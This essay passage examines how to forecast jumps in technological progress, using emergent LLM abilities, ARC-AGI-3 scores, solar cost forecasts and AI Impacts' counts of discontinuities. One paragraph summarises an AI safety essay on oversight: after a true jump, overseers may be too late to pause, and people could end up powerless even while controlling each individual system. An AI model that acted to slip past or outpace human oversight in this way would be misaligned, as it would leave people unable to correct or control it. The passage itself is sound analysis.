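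The threshold mechanism may matter more for AI, because a machine often has to be good enough at every part of a job before it can replace a person. By the time a car can drive safely everywhere, it might notice bicycles far better than any human does. Cyclists' safety could then improve suddenly when such cars come into use, even though the software had improved gradually. This effect is smaller when people can use the machine for part of the job, as drivers already do with computer navigation. But drivers can't so easily use a machine's quick reactions before it can steer safely.

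### Emergent abilities

AI researchers also disagreed about measures in the early 2020s. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plotted scores on many tasks against the computation used to train each model. On several tasks, including simple arithmetic, models scored close to chance over a wide range of sizes, then did much better beyond some point, which extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted.

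Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often produced the leap. Many of the tasks gave credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-symbol answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
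|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the curves became much smoother. Using larger sets of questions, they also found that small models performed better than chance after all. The transatlantic flight record had a similar effect, because flights that got only halfway didn't count.

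The leap can still be important despite their result. A bookkeeper cannot use a sum with one wrong digit, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters in practice. A smoother measure is still useful as a warning that the all-or-nothing score is about to rise. Both papers plotted performance against model scale (training computation or number of parameters), not dates. A leap on such a graph becomes a jump in time only if developers move quickly from the smaller scale to the larger one.

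Two papers from 2025 make it harder to attribute every jump to the scoring rule. In *Distributional Scaling for Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run either mastered the skill or largely failed. The share of successful runs changed gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results and found that performance on individual tasks followed a simple predictable trend only 39% of the time. A smoother scoring rule therefore sometimes reveals a predictable trend, but forecasters can't rely on it to do so.

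### A leap on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games in which an AI has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in late July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in early September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Over the same period, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, kept roughly its earlier pace.

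Astra also scored 99.9% on the same games with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the other harness even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard one. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 on the standard harness.

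Widely repeated comparisons set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the lower figure came from the standard harness, so a large part of the gap reflects a change of test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described tripling Sol's scores in July by retaining its reasoning and condensing its conversations. A forecaster can reasonably use either harness, depending on whether the question is how models compare under equal conditions or what a developer can get out of its own model, but all the scores in a single trend have to come from the same one.

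Even on comparable scores, the size of the leap depends on the scale. A percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a model that improves steadily often traces an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·(a − d)))

Here a is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the test, and k sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging gives ln(score / (1 − score)) = k·(a − d). The left side is the log-odds of the score, which rises in a straight line if ability does.

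| Date in 2026 | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| Late July | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| Early September | 62.7% | 0.5 |

In percentage points, the record gained about 30 in the first four months and another 32.5 in the next six weeks, which put Astra about three months ahead of a straight line through the first two scores. In log-odds, Astra arrived almost exactly on schedule. Two earlier scores make a very weak baseline, and this benchmark may not follow the S-shaped curve that a straight line in log-odds implies. Still, the two measures disagree, so a forecaster cannot tell from the scores alone whether Astra was a jump in ability. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, called it a "meaningful step change", citing how efficiently it learns as well as its score. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

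A broad index can rise steadily while scores on the tests within it jump one after another. In this invented example, ability grows at a constant rate, and scores on three tests follow the curve above, with k = 2 and difficulties of 1, 3 and 5.

| Ability | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.2% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 33% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% | 67% |
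| 6 | 100% | 99.8% | 88% | 96% |

Each test in turn jumps by 76 points, while the average rises by about 30 each time. Unlike an average, Epoch AI's index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can keep rising after models have solved the easier tests.

Progress is hard to see in a single benchmark score near 0% or 100%. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is a gain of 5.8 in log-odds. An equal gain before that would have taken the score from about 0.0015% to 0.5%, and nobody would have noticed it. Another equal gain would take it only from 62.7% to 99.8%, after which the benchmark could no longer measure improvement.

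A broad index hides sudden gains in one skill because the other tests outweigh them. This is harmless if the skill has little practical use. But if learning the rules of an unfamiliar situation is the last skill a system needs to do some job alone, a jump on a benchmark for that skill could matter a great deal even though the index hardly moves.

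## When a departure from trend is a surprise

The size of a jump is the distance, in years, between an outcome and a single extrapolated line. An outcome is a surprise if a forecaster gave it a low probability before it happened. The line doesn't give probabilities, so the forecaster also needs a predictive distribution, which gives the probability that the measure will fall in any given range.

Solar power illustrates the difference. In 2013, solar modules cost about 82 cents per watt of capacity, and the price had been falling by around 10% a year. A price of 27 cents in 2014 would have been ten years ahead of that trend, and so would a price of 11 cents in 2023. The 2014 price would have astonished people who knew the industry. But a forecaster using the method described below would have put the chance of a price of 11 cents or less in 2023 at about 8%, because ten years leave plenty of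 time for a trend to drift.

The words "or less" matter because any exact price is very improbable, even the one the forecaster thinks most likely. To judge how surprising an outcome was, one adds up the probabilities of that outcome and of everything more extreme. The answer depends on what the forecaster knew at the time, so the same event can surprise the public and not the engineers. (Grace's "robust" label is a rough judgment of this kind, made without calculating a probability.)

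### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide a predictive distribution should be. They treat progress as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of a product's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling), and n is the shock, whose standard deviation is K. With an ordinary trend line, shocks are temporary, so the forecast returns to the old line after an unusually good year. In a random walk, each year's change starts from the previous year's cost, so a forecaster who uses one expects a jump in level to last.

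To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last m years, multiply it by τ and add the result to the current value. The average depends only on the first and last costs in the window, like AI Impacts' growth rates. The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, which adds τK² to the expected squared error. It can also go wrong because the estimated drift is off. The variance of that estimate is K²/m, and projecting the drift τ years ahead multiplies the variance by τ². Altogether:

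expected squared error = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The table gives the square root of this, which is the typical size of the error, as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | From 16 yearly changes | Drift known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

Future shocks and uncertainty about the rate of progress contribute equally to forecast error when the forecast reaches as far forward as the data reach back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the rate matters more. Estimating K from the same data also multiplies the expected ratio of squared error to the estimated K² by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 with five yearly changes and about 1.07 with 33.

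### Testing the formula on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost data for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. For each one, they went back to an earlier date and used only the six most recent years of costs available then to forecast every later year they could check, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

The errors grew with the horizon as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year. A carry-over of 63% nearly doubles the predicted squared errors over long horizons, and the model then matches both the size of the errors and how often large ones occur. Longer windows, up to 16 years, reduced the errors about as much as expected. There was some evidence that progress tended to be slower than forecast more than 11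 years ahead, but few of the series are long enough to test this.

Farmer and Lafond chose the 63% carry-over to fit the size of the errors, which makes the match less impressive. When they estimated the carry-over directly from the individual series, the average was only about 25%, too low to explain the errors. The higher figure may partly compensate for something the model leaves out, such as changes in slope. Still, they fit thousands of forecasts over 20 horizons by adjusting only one number.

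The choice of technologies is a bigger limitation for anyone interested in jumps. Most of the 53 are chemicals, and all the data are costs or prices. A cost series starts only after someone is selling the product, so it can't include an event like aeroplanes suddenly beating a speed record held by ships. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies that had not clearly improved over the whole series, including US nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which technologies to leave out.

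On this model, ten years of extra progress within a single year should almost never happen. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. A typical yearly shock is therefore worth about 21 months of progress for a product whose cost falls by 2% a year, and about ten months for one whose cost falls by 39%. A ten-year jump would be nearly six typical shocks for the slow product and more than twelve for the fast one. AI Impacts nevertheless found many jumps of that size, though often over gaps of several years. A forecaster who applies the random walk to a record that a new kind of machine could take over should add some probability for a much larger advance.

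### Checking a forecast for solar power

Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast for solar module prices, based on 33 yearly changes, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. Their median forecast for 2030 is about 15 cents a watt. The standard deviation of the log price is about 1.03 by then, and the log of the 2013 price is 1.7 above the median forecast, or about 1.65 standard deviations. This gives their reported 5% probability that modules will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

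The same calculation for 2023 gives a middle value of about 30 cents and a 95% range from 7 cents to $1.26. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical module cost for that year of $260 per kilowatt, or 26 cents a watt, in 2020 dollars, which would be a little lower in the forecast's 2013 dollars. The forecast did well, but its range was so wide that most plausible prices would have fallen inside it.

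Wright's law says that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on this law with forecasts based on time alone, and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Knowing how much of a product companies have made therefore seems to do little to reduce surprises. Baumgärtner and Farmer explain that production has generally grown exponentially, which makes the two methods nearly equivalent. They expect the forecasts to diverge once the growth of solar and wind power slows.

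*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies, made from various past years, with costs in 2019. Every method tested underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, whereas Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts had tended to overestimate it. The six technologies came from one sector and were all checked in the same year, so they may have beaten their forecasts for a shared reason. The result therefore isn't strong evidence that trend forecasts are too cautious in general. It does suggest that errors in related technologies tend to occur together, which makes six such surprises weaker evidence against a method than six unrelated ones.

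### Doubt about the trend

The random walk represents uncertainty about the rate of progress by widening a single distribution. Sometimes, though, the uncertainty is between a few specific rates. METR's time-horizon data, for example, give a doubling time of 196.5 days when measured from 2019 and 88.6 days when measured from 2024. A forecaster who thinks either rate could continue would expect 1.86 doublings over the next year at the slower rate and 4.12 at the faster one.

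Suppose the error around each trend is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, and the forecaster considers the two trends equally likely. These are assumptions for illustration, not estimates from METR's data. Now suppose the measure doubles 3.6 times in the year, about a twelvefold increase.

On the slow trend, 3.6 doublings would have taken 707 days, so the result is 342 days early. It is 2.9 standard deviations above what the slow trend implies, and a forecaster who was certain of that trend would have given a result at least this high a probability of 0.2%. One who was certain of the fast trend would have given it 81%. For the forecaster who is unsure, the probability is the average of the two:

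0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 81% ≈ 40%

So the result is not a surprise, even though it is nearly a year ahead of one reasonable trend. It is still strong evidence for the fast trend. A value of exactly 3.6 is about 47 times as likely on the fast trend as on the slow one, so by Bayes' rule the forecaster's probability for the fast trend rises from 50% to 98%.

Equal weights are generous to the fast trend. The next table shows what happens with others.

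| Probability given to the fast trend beforehand | Probability of 3.6 doublings or more | Probability of the fast trend after observing 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 32% |
| 5% | 4% | 71% |
| 20% | 16% | 92% |
| 50% | 40% | 98% |

A forecaster who gives the fast trend even a 5% chance assigns the result more than 20 times the probability that a forecaster who rules the trend out does. The second forecaster's probability for the fast trend also stays at zero, however many fast years follow, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. In practice, that forecaster would start to doubt the model, but the calculation doesn't determine when.

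Averaging the two trends into one line would be a mistake. The average is 2.99 doublings, but the forecaster who weights the trends equally should give only a 7% probability to a result within 0.3 doublings of it, compared with 19% for a result within 0.3 doublings of the fast trend. A graph showing only the average line would make the more likely outcome look like the bigger departure.

### Jumps that people could foresee

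A forecaster can sometimes expect a jump in one measure because of steady progress in another. The first intercontinental missiles cut the minimum time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes, because they had to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Grace points out that a forecaster following rocket speeds could have predicted this.

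Such a forecaster would have known the size of the jump better than its date. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fastest rockets reach half the necessary speed and that rocket speed doubles every 7 to 14 years. Rockets should then reach the necessary speed in 7 to 14 years. Until they do, a sensible forecast of the delivery record has one peak at the speed of aircraft, another above 7,000 knots, and almost nothing in between. If the forecaster gives rockets a 10% chance of reaching the necessary speed by a particular year, the average of the forecast for that year is nearly 1,000 knots, a speed that neither technology is likely to produce. The missile would still be hundreds of years ahead of the aircraft trend, but this forecaster would have given it a one-in-ten chance.

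This depends on choosing the right second measure before the event. People could track rocket speeds in the 1940s and 1950s, and the physics linking speed to range was well known. There was much less warning of nuclear weapons, because physicists realized late that a bomb was possible, and no data on chemical explosives would have helped.

Looking at the parts of a total can also reveal a coming slowdown. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into the turbine and everything else needed to build a wind farm, such as installation and permits. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year, but the other construction costs have not fallen. If both patterns continue, the other costs will make up a growing share of the total, and wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. They forecast $43 in 2050. Someone who extended the exponential decline in total cost would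 be surprised when it levelled off. Solar power has no such floor in their forecast because both parts of its construction cost have fallen by about 12% a year.

### Surprises close to the trend

Progress can also stay near its trend and still surprise people who had a reason to expect something else. In 1957 physicists published what is now the standard theory of superconductivity, and according to Grace, people understood it to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found one at around that temperature, made of a ceramic instead of a metal alloy. The discovery won a Nobel Prize, but it was not far above the earlier trend in record temperatures, so someone who knew only the trend would have been less surprised than someone who knew the theory.

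The big jump, to 93 kelvin, came a year later. By then, physicists had good reason to doubt the supposed limit and to think other ceramics might do better. That should have widened their predictive distributions, so the 140-year jump may have surprised them less than the small step before it.

Solar power is a less dramatic example. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that people could have predicted its fall in cost much earlier by extrapolating past trends, and that the few who did received little attention. By contrast, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts for the United States were off by roughly a factor of three for several decades, while actual costs generally rose.

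Experts also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report that reviews of past forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with too many outcomes falling outside the experts' stated ranges. Meng and colleagues found that the models' ranges captured the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and that the models' central forecasts were also closer. For 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

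Forecasters can be surprised by an ordinary result if their range is too narrow. If a measure's yearly errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, a result at least 0.7 doublings above the trend has a probability of 12%. A forecaster who believes the standard deviation is only 0.3 doublings gives the same result a probability of 1%, and may mistake overconfidence for unusual progress. Detecting overconfidence requires checking many forecasts, since a single result outside the range could also be bad luck. Panels make this possible when they publish probabilities with dates and clear definitions. Where a panel has forecast both a benchmark score and its effect on the economy, the two are worth checking separately, because people can be right about the score and wrong about the effect.

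### Hindsight and time to react

Some critics think the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is nearly useless for judging the risks of AI. They argue that a researcher with enough archives and measures to choose from can find a smooth curve leading up to anything. Coronavirus infections followed a smooth curve, for example, but the pandemic still felt sudden. These critics think it is more useful to ask whether the people affected had time to notice and change what they were doing. The Aztecs could not prepare for steady progress in European shipbuilding because they saw none of it until the ships arrived.

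Researchers don't have to look for smoothness, though, and an honest one will often call an advance abrupt despite finding intermediate steps. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last, but one can still classify it as a discontinuity because huge state funding compressed the progress into a few years. Radar also meets the critics' own test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. If some researchers do explain away real jumps, their counts give a minimum number of jumps.

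Critics are right that a curve drawn years later is little evidence of how surprising an event was at the time. A forecast can use only what the forecaster knew, so a trend that only a few specialists were following does not make an event expected for anyone else. The same applies when a company tests an unreleased AI model every week and sees steady improvement, while outsiders see only the finished product. The hindsight problem comes from choosing the measure and the curve afterwards, so forecasters can avoid it by writing both down in advance. A prediction of continuous progress on a named measure, with a stated range of error, can be proved wrong.

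The reply is right that progress can come in small steps without being gradual in any useful sense. It is weaker on who decides whether progress was gradual. Classifying radar requires a judgment about what counts as fast, and another researcher might treat each version as a normal step in a well-funded programme. Asking whether people could react doesn't remove this difficulty, because the answer differs between groups. British radar engineers had years to prepare for changes that German submarine crews faced in a few months.

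Reaction time can at least be estimated separately from surprise. Suppose people take notice when a measure reaches one level, w, and that serious harm becomes possible at a higher level, c. If the measure doubles every D days, the time between the two is

warning time = D · log₂(c / w)

If people notice progress at a tenth of the dangerous level, 3.3 doublings remain before it reaches that level. That takes about 21 months if the doubling time is 196.5 days, and under ten months if it is 88.6 days. Both cases are on trend, so neither would surprise a good forecaster. But a regulator that needs a year to act would be in time only on the slower trend.

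A jump shortens the warning further and can remove it. *Continuity Assumptions*, an essay on AI safety, argues that when progress is continuous, the people overseeing AI can see important variables rising more steeply and slow down or pause, but that after a true jump it is usually too late. Even with continuous progress, they can respond in time only if they are watching the right variables and have the power to stop. The essay also warns that continuity alone does not make AI safe, since people could control each individual system and still end up powerless, with little idea of what is going on.

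## How often large jumps have occurred

A base rate is how often an event has occurred in comparable cases. A forecaster with no special reason to expect a jump in some measure can start from the base rate of jumps in other technologies and adjust it. The most detailed figures come from AI Impacts, whose researchers looked where they thought jumps were likely. Their results are good evidence that large jumps happen but, because of this selection, weaker evidence of how often they happen.

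### The AI Impacts count

Researchers at AI Impacts collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and public suggestions, including answers to the 2015 bounty. For each candidate, they picked measures that the invention might have changed, strongly preferring those with available data. They then checked every eligible record in each series, not just the one that had drawn their attention. They covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as bridge spans, book production and chess programs.

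| Kind of jump | Jumps | Events behind them | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years or more | 88 | 63 | 20 |
| A hundred years or more | 39 | 29 | 15 |
| Robust, ten years or more | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| Robust, a hundred years or more | 14 | 10 | 12 |

Jumps outnumber events because one invention can set records on several measures. Among the 14 jumps in the last row, the Pyramid of Djoser counts three times, once for each of three overlapping series of structure heights. The Great Eastern and the first non-stop transatlantic flight count twice each. Grace considers the number of events more meaningful than the number of jumps, because a researcher can always define another similar trend.

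These are the ten events that produced large robust jumps:

| Event | Date | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
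| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers, and of weapons, across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
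| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) dates the missile to 1958, but the Soviet Union first tested the R-7 successfully in August 1957. The figure for the Great Eastern assumes exponential growth, and it falls to 11 or 13 years if growth is hyperbolic instead.

Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic, on three closely related measures. All the events except the pyramid fall between 1858 and 1987. Grace notes that most of the smaller and less certain jumps also came after 1800, perhaps because progress sped up and perhaps because the data are better. She sees no obvious increase in their frequency since then. Nine events since 1900 produced robust jumps of ten years or more, and seven of them had happened by 1960.

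Five more events produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years: the armoured warship Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2, some metal pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. The pellets were 35 years ahead of the altitude trend after one day of travel, but they kept moving away from the Earth, so the size of that jump depends on when one measures it.

The largest jump AI Impacts found was the height of the Eiffel Tower. Compared with the tallest structures ever built, the tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend, because builders had barely improved on the pyramids. AI Impacts also compared it with the tallest freestanding structure standing at the time. That record changed more often because several tall church spires did not survive, and the tower was only 54 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts counts the 54-year jump as robust, but not the 10,000-year one.

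The bridge data show how much the list depends on Grace's judgment. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* finds four bridges more than a century ahead of trend: the Chakzam Bridge of 1430 (2,230 years), the Menai Suspension Bridge of 1826 (146), the Great Suspension Bridge of 1834 (403) and the George Washington Bridge (132). Grace listed only the George Washington Bridge, although its jump is the smallest of the four. The Chakzam and Great Suspension bridges also remained at least moderate jumps under every straight-line trend the researchers tried. A more lenient judge might have included those two, making 12 events instead of ten.

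### Trends without large jumps

Twenty-six of the 38 trends had no large robust jump, and 18 had no jump of even ten years. Computer chess was one of the smoothest. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the best program each year from 1984 to 2018, and the ratings rose so steadily that a 2008 program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, was also less than ten years ahead of its trend. These were the only two AI trends in the study, and neither is strong evidence that AI progresses smoothly, because a ten-year jump is almost impossible in a fast-moving field.

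Particle accelerators, which physicists use to smash particles together, progressed fairly smoothly on all three measures of their energy. Breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear of the barrel, produced no jump in firing rate because other guns already fired about as fast.

The researchers found no jump in American syphilis cases or deaths when penicillin arrived, although they had expected the drug to stand out. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. The previous drug seems to have been about as effective for patients who took it, though much more unpleasant. Doctors were still giving patients mercury shortly before that drug, so treatment was already improving very quickly before penicillin. Grace's impression is that an invention's fame is only loosely related to whether it caused a jump.

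### One count, several base rates

The same 14 large robust jumps give very different base rates depending on the denominator.

| Denominator | All trends | Trends with at least one such jump |
|---|---|---|
| Trends | 32% | 100% |
| Years in a trend | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| New data points | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| Total progress | 14% | 38% |

The share of trends with a jump helps estimate whether a measure will jump at some point in its history, but not whether it will jump within a fixed period, because AI Impacts' series range from three years of image-recognition contests to about 12,000 years of tall structures. The share also depends on how finely one divides technology. The 12 trends with a large robust jump belong to nine of the 21 areas, so the share of areas is 43%.

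To estimate the chance of a jump by a certain date, a forecaster needs the yearly rate. If each of n independent trends has a 0.1% chance every year, the chance of at least one large robust jump within t years is

1 − 0.999^(n·t)

The chance of a large jump in a single trend over a decade is about 1%. Across 100 trends, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Someone who cares about a single measure can reasonably plan for ordinary progress and keep a small reserve for surprises. Those who follow technology as a whole should expect about one such jump every ten years, without knowing which trend it will occur in.

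Real trends aren't independent. The transatlantic flight, for example, set two records at once. If the 100 trends fell into ten groups of ten whose members always jumped together, the chance of any jump in a decade would be only about 10%, but ten trends would then jump at once, so the expected number of jumps would still be one.

The yearly rate depends on the method of averaging. The 0.1% figure is the average of the separate rates for each trend, so a short series counts as much as a long one. Pooling all the years gives only about 0.02%. Fourteen jumps at that rate imply some 70,000 trend-years, about half of them from the three series of structure heights that go back to 10,000 BC. For 100 independent trends, the chance of at least one jump in a decade would be 63% at the 0.1% rate and 18% at the pooled rate. The 0.1% rate is more sensible for modern technology, since the pooled rate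 depends so heavily on millennia of slow progress and poor data.

In AI Impacts' trends, 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, and this is the relevant figure for forecasting whether the next record will be a jump. A measure that sets ten records in the next decade would have about a 13% chance of a large robust jump using this per-record figure, but 1% using the yearly rate. The two forecasts differ because new points in these trends typically came more than a decade apart. In a field that sets a record every month, the per-record figure would imply an 82% chance per decade. That is hard to believe when each monthly improvement has so little time to accumulate, so the yearly rate is the safer guide there.

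The share of total progress made in large jumps helps estimate whether a technology will pass some important level during a jump or through ordinary improvement. If the level is equally likely to lie anywhere in the range that the record covers, there is about a 14% chance that a large robust jump crosses it, or 16% if progress is measured on a logarithmic scale.

The shares behind the 14% average vary widely. The first nuclear weapons account for more than 99.9% of the gain in the explosives series, which ends soon after them, while the Pyramid of Djoser accounts for about 6% of the rise in structure heights up to the Burj Khalifa. On a logarithmic scale, the shares are roughly 85% and 31% respectively. The 14% is therefore a poor guide to any particular measure unless the forecaster knows nothing else about it.

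### Selection, thin data and mistakes

A more serious problem with all these figures is that AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

A crude correction is to leave out one large robust jump from each of the 12 trends that had any, as though that jump were the reason for studying the trend. This leaves two of the 14 jumps, one of the telegraph cables and either the flight or the missile, and cuts the yearly rate to roughly a seventh. It probably overcorrects, because Grace reports that the team found many jumps where it was not specifically looking for them.

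At first, she took the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, because many suggested cases turned out to be smooth. Better suggestions arrived later, and systematic checking found more. She concluded that jumps, including large ones, are more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Part of the increase comes from the formula flagging records that nobody would pick out on a graph.

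Some errors push the count down. The researchers studied certain trends over only part of their history, so they may have missed jumps outside that period. They also left possible jumps off the list where early data were thin. Balloons put the altitude record 1,032 years ahead of trend in 1784 and 1,693 years ahead in 1803, and Columbus's second voyage in 1493 put the speed of messages across the Atlantic 1,465 years ahead. All three jumps are bigger than the Paris Gun's, but none is among the ten. Data from before the early cotton gins are also thin. Some of these advances may have been as abrupt as they look, but nobody can tell without better records of what came before.

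Grace had corrected enough mistakes to be sure that more remained. She would not be surprised if further work changed the list of ten by one or two events, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. A change of three would alter the rates by around 30%, much less than the fivefold difference between the two yearly averages. Her estimate covers mistakes within the trends she studied, not the selection problem.

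### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

A less selective list of technologies would give a better base rate. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) records Sempere's verdicts on 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. He expected the list to be roughly random for this purpose because Wikipedia's editors were not thinking about jumps when they wrote it. It includes hearing aids, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines, the last of which have made no progress.

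Sempere judged that 19 of the 50 technologies plausibly had a jump, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably did not. He rated 12 of the jumps (24%) "big": aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, the automobile, the transistor, and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying DNA. He guessed that a third of these 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large robust jump, or four of the 50 technologies (8%).

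He also estimated the yearly chance of a big jump. Excluding printing, the average wait before the first big jump was 88 years, counting from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later. He converted this to about a 1% chance a year for technologies that ever have a big jump. Multiplying that by the roughly 10% chance that a technology has a large robust jump gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' average.

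The agreement offers limited reassurance because the one-third is a guess and the 88 years come only from technologies that did jump. Forecasters can't know in advance which technologies will jump, so their yearly rate must also count the years without a jump in the others. The 11 big jumps took 969 years of waiting in total. If the other 38 technologies had each gone 150 years without a big jump (an invented figure), the rate of first big jumps would be about 0.16% a year instead of 1%.

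The individual verdicts are also impressionistic. Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia article on each technology and wrote a sentence or two. For aviation, he credits the Wright brothers, whom he calls "more analytical and capable than any before them", but doesn't name a measure, an earlier trend or the size of the jump. This informal method let him include technologies for which nobody has good figures, whereas AI Impacts could study only what it could count. But he recognised that someone interested in jumps may see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's judgments.

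Critics disputed some of his cases. He had linked the transistor's jump to the MOSFET, the type that made modern computer chips possible. They replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and that computations per dollar kept rising at almost the same rate around 1959, when the MOSFET was invented. One critic also thought that powered flight and PCR looked like first steps away from zero, which would have little bearing on AI. Excluding the transistor, powered flight and PCR leaves nine big jumps, or 18%.

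The objection to petroleum was that consumption of any better product rises sharply when it replaces a worse one, so the cost of heating a home would be a fairer measure. For cars, Sempere was referring to Ford's faster production, but carmakers had put little effort into production speed before then. Excluding these two as well lowers the share to 14%. Not all the arguments implied fewer jumps. Sempere had rated cryptography's jump as medium and tied it to the one-time pad, an unbreakable code. One reader thought the real jump came in 1976, when Diffie and Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others could overhear.

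A member of the AI Impacts team compared the two studies. The project had already investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, seven of which he had rated as plausible big jumps, and found large, robust jumps in three. Three in seven is about 43%, a little higher than Sempere's guess of a third, and would mean about five large, robust jumps in the 50.

The same person warned that categories such as robotics contain many separate technologies, so they have more chances to include a jump. The rate for a single technology could be much lower. Sempere checked this by splitting his list into 21 broad categories and 29 narrower ones, and found big jumps in 24% of each. But with so few cases he could easily have missed a real difference, and medium jumps were more common in the broad group (29% against 10%).

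### Steps and waits in academic research

It is hard to get a more systematic count from academic studies because researchers use the key terms inconsistently. Verhoeven and colleagues analysed 4,407 articles that call innovations "radical", "breakthrough", "discontinuous" or "disruptive", and found that the terms are as ambiguous now as they were two decades ago. Adding up the cases in these articles would mix jumps in performance with changes in skills, customers and market leaders.

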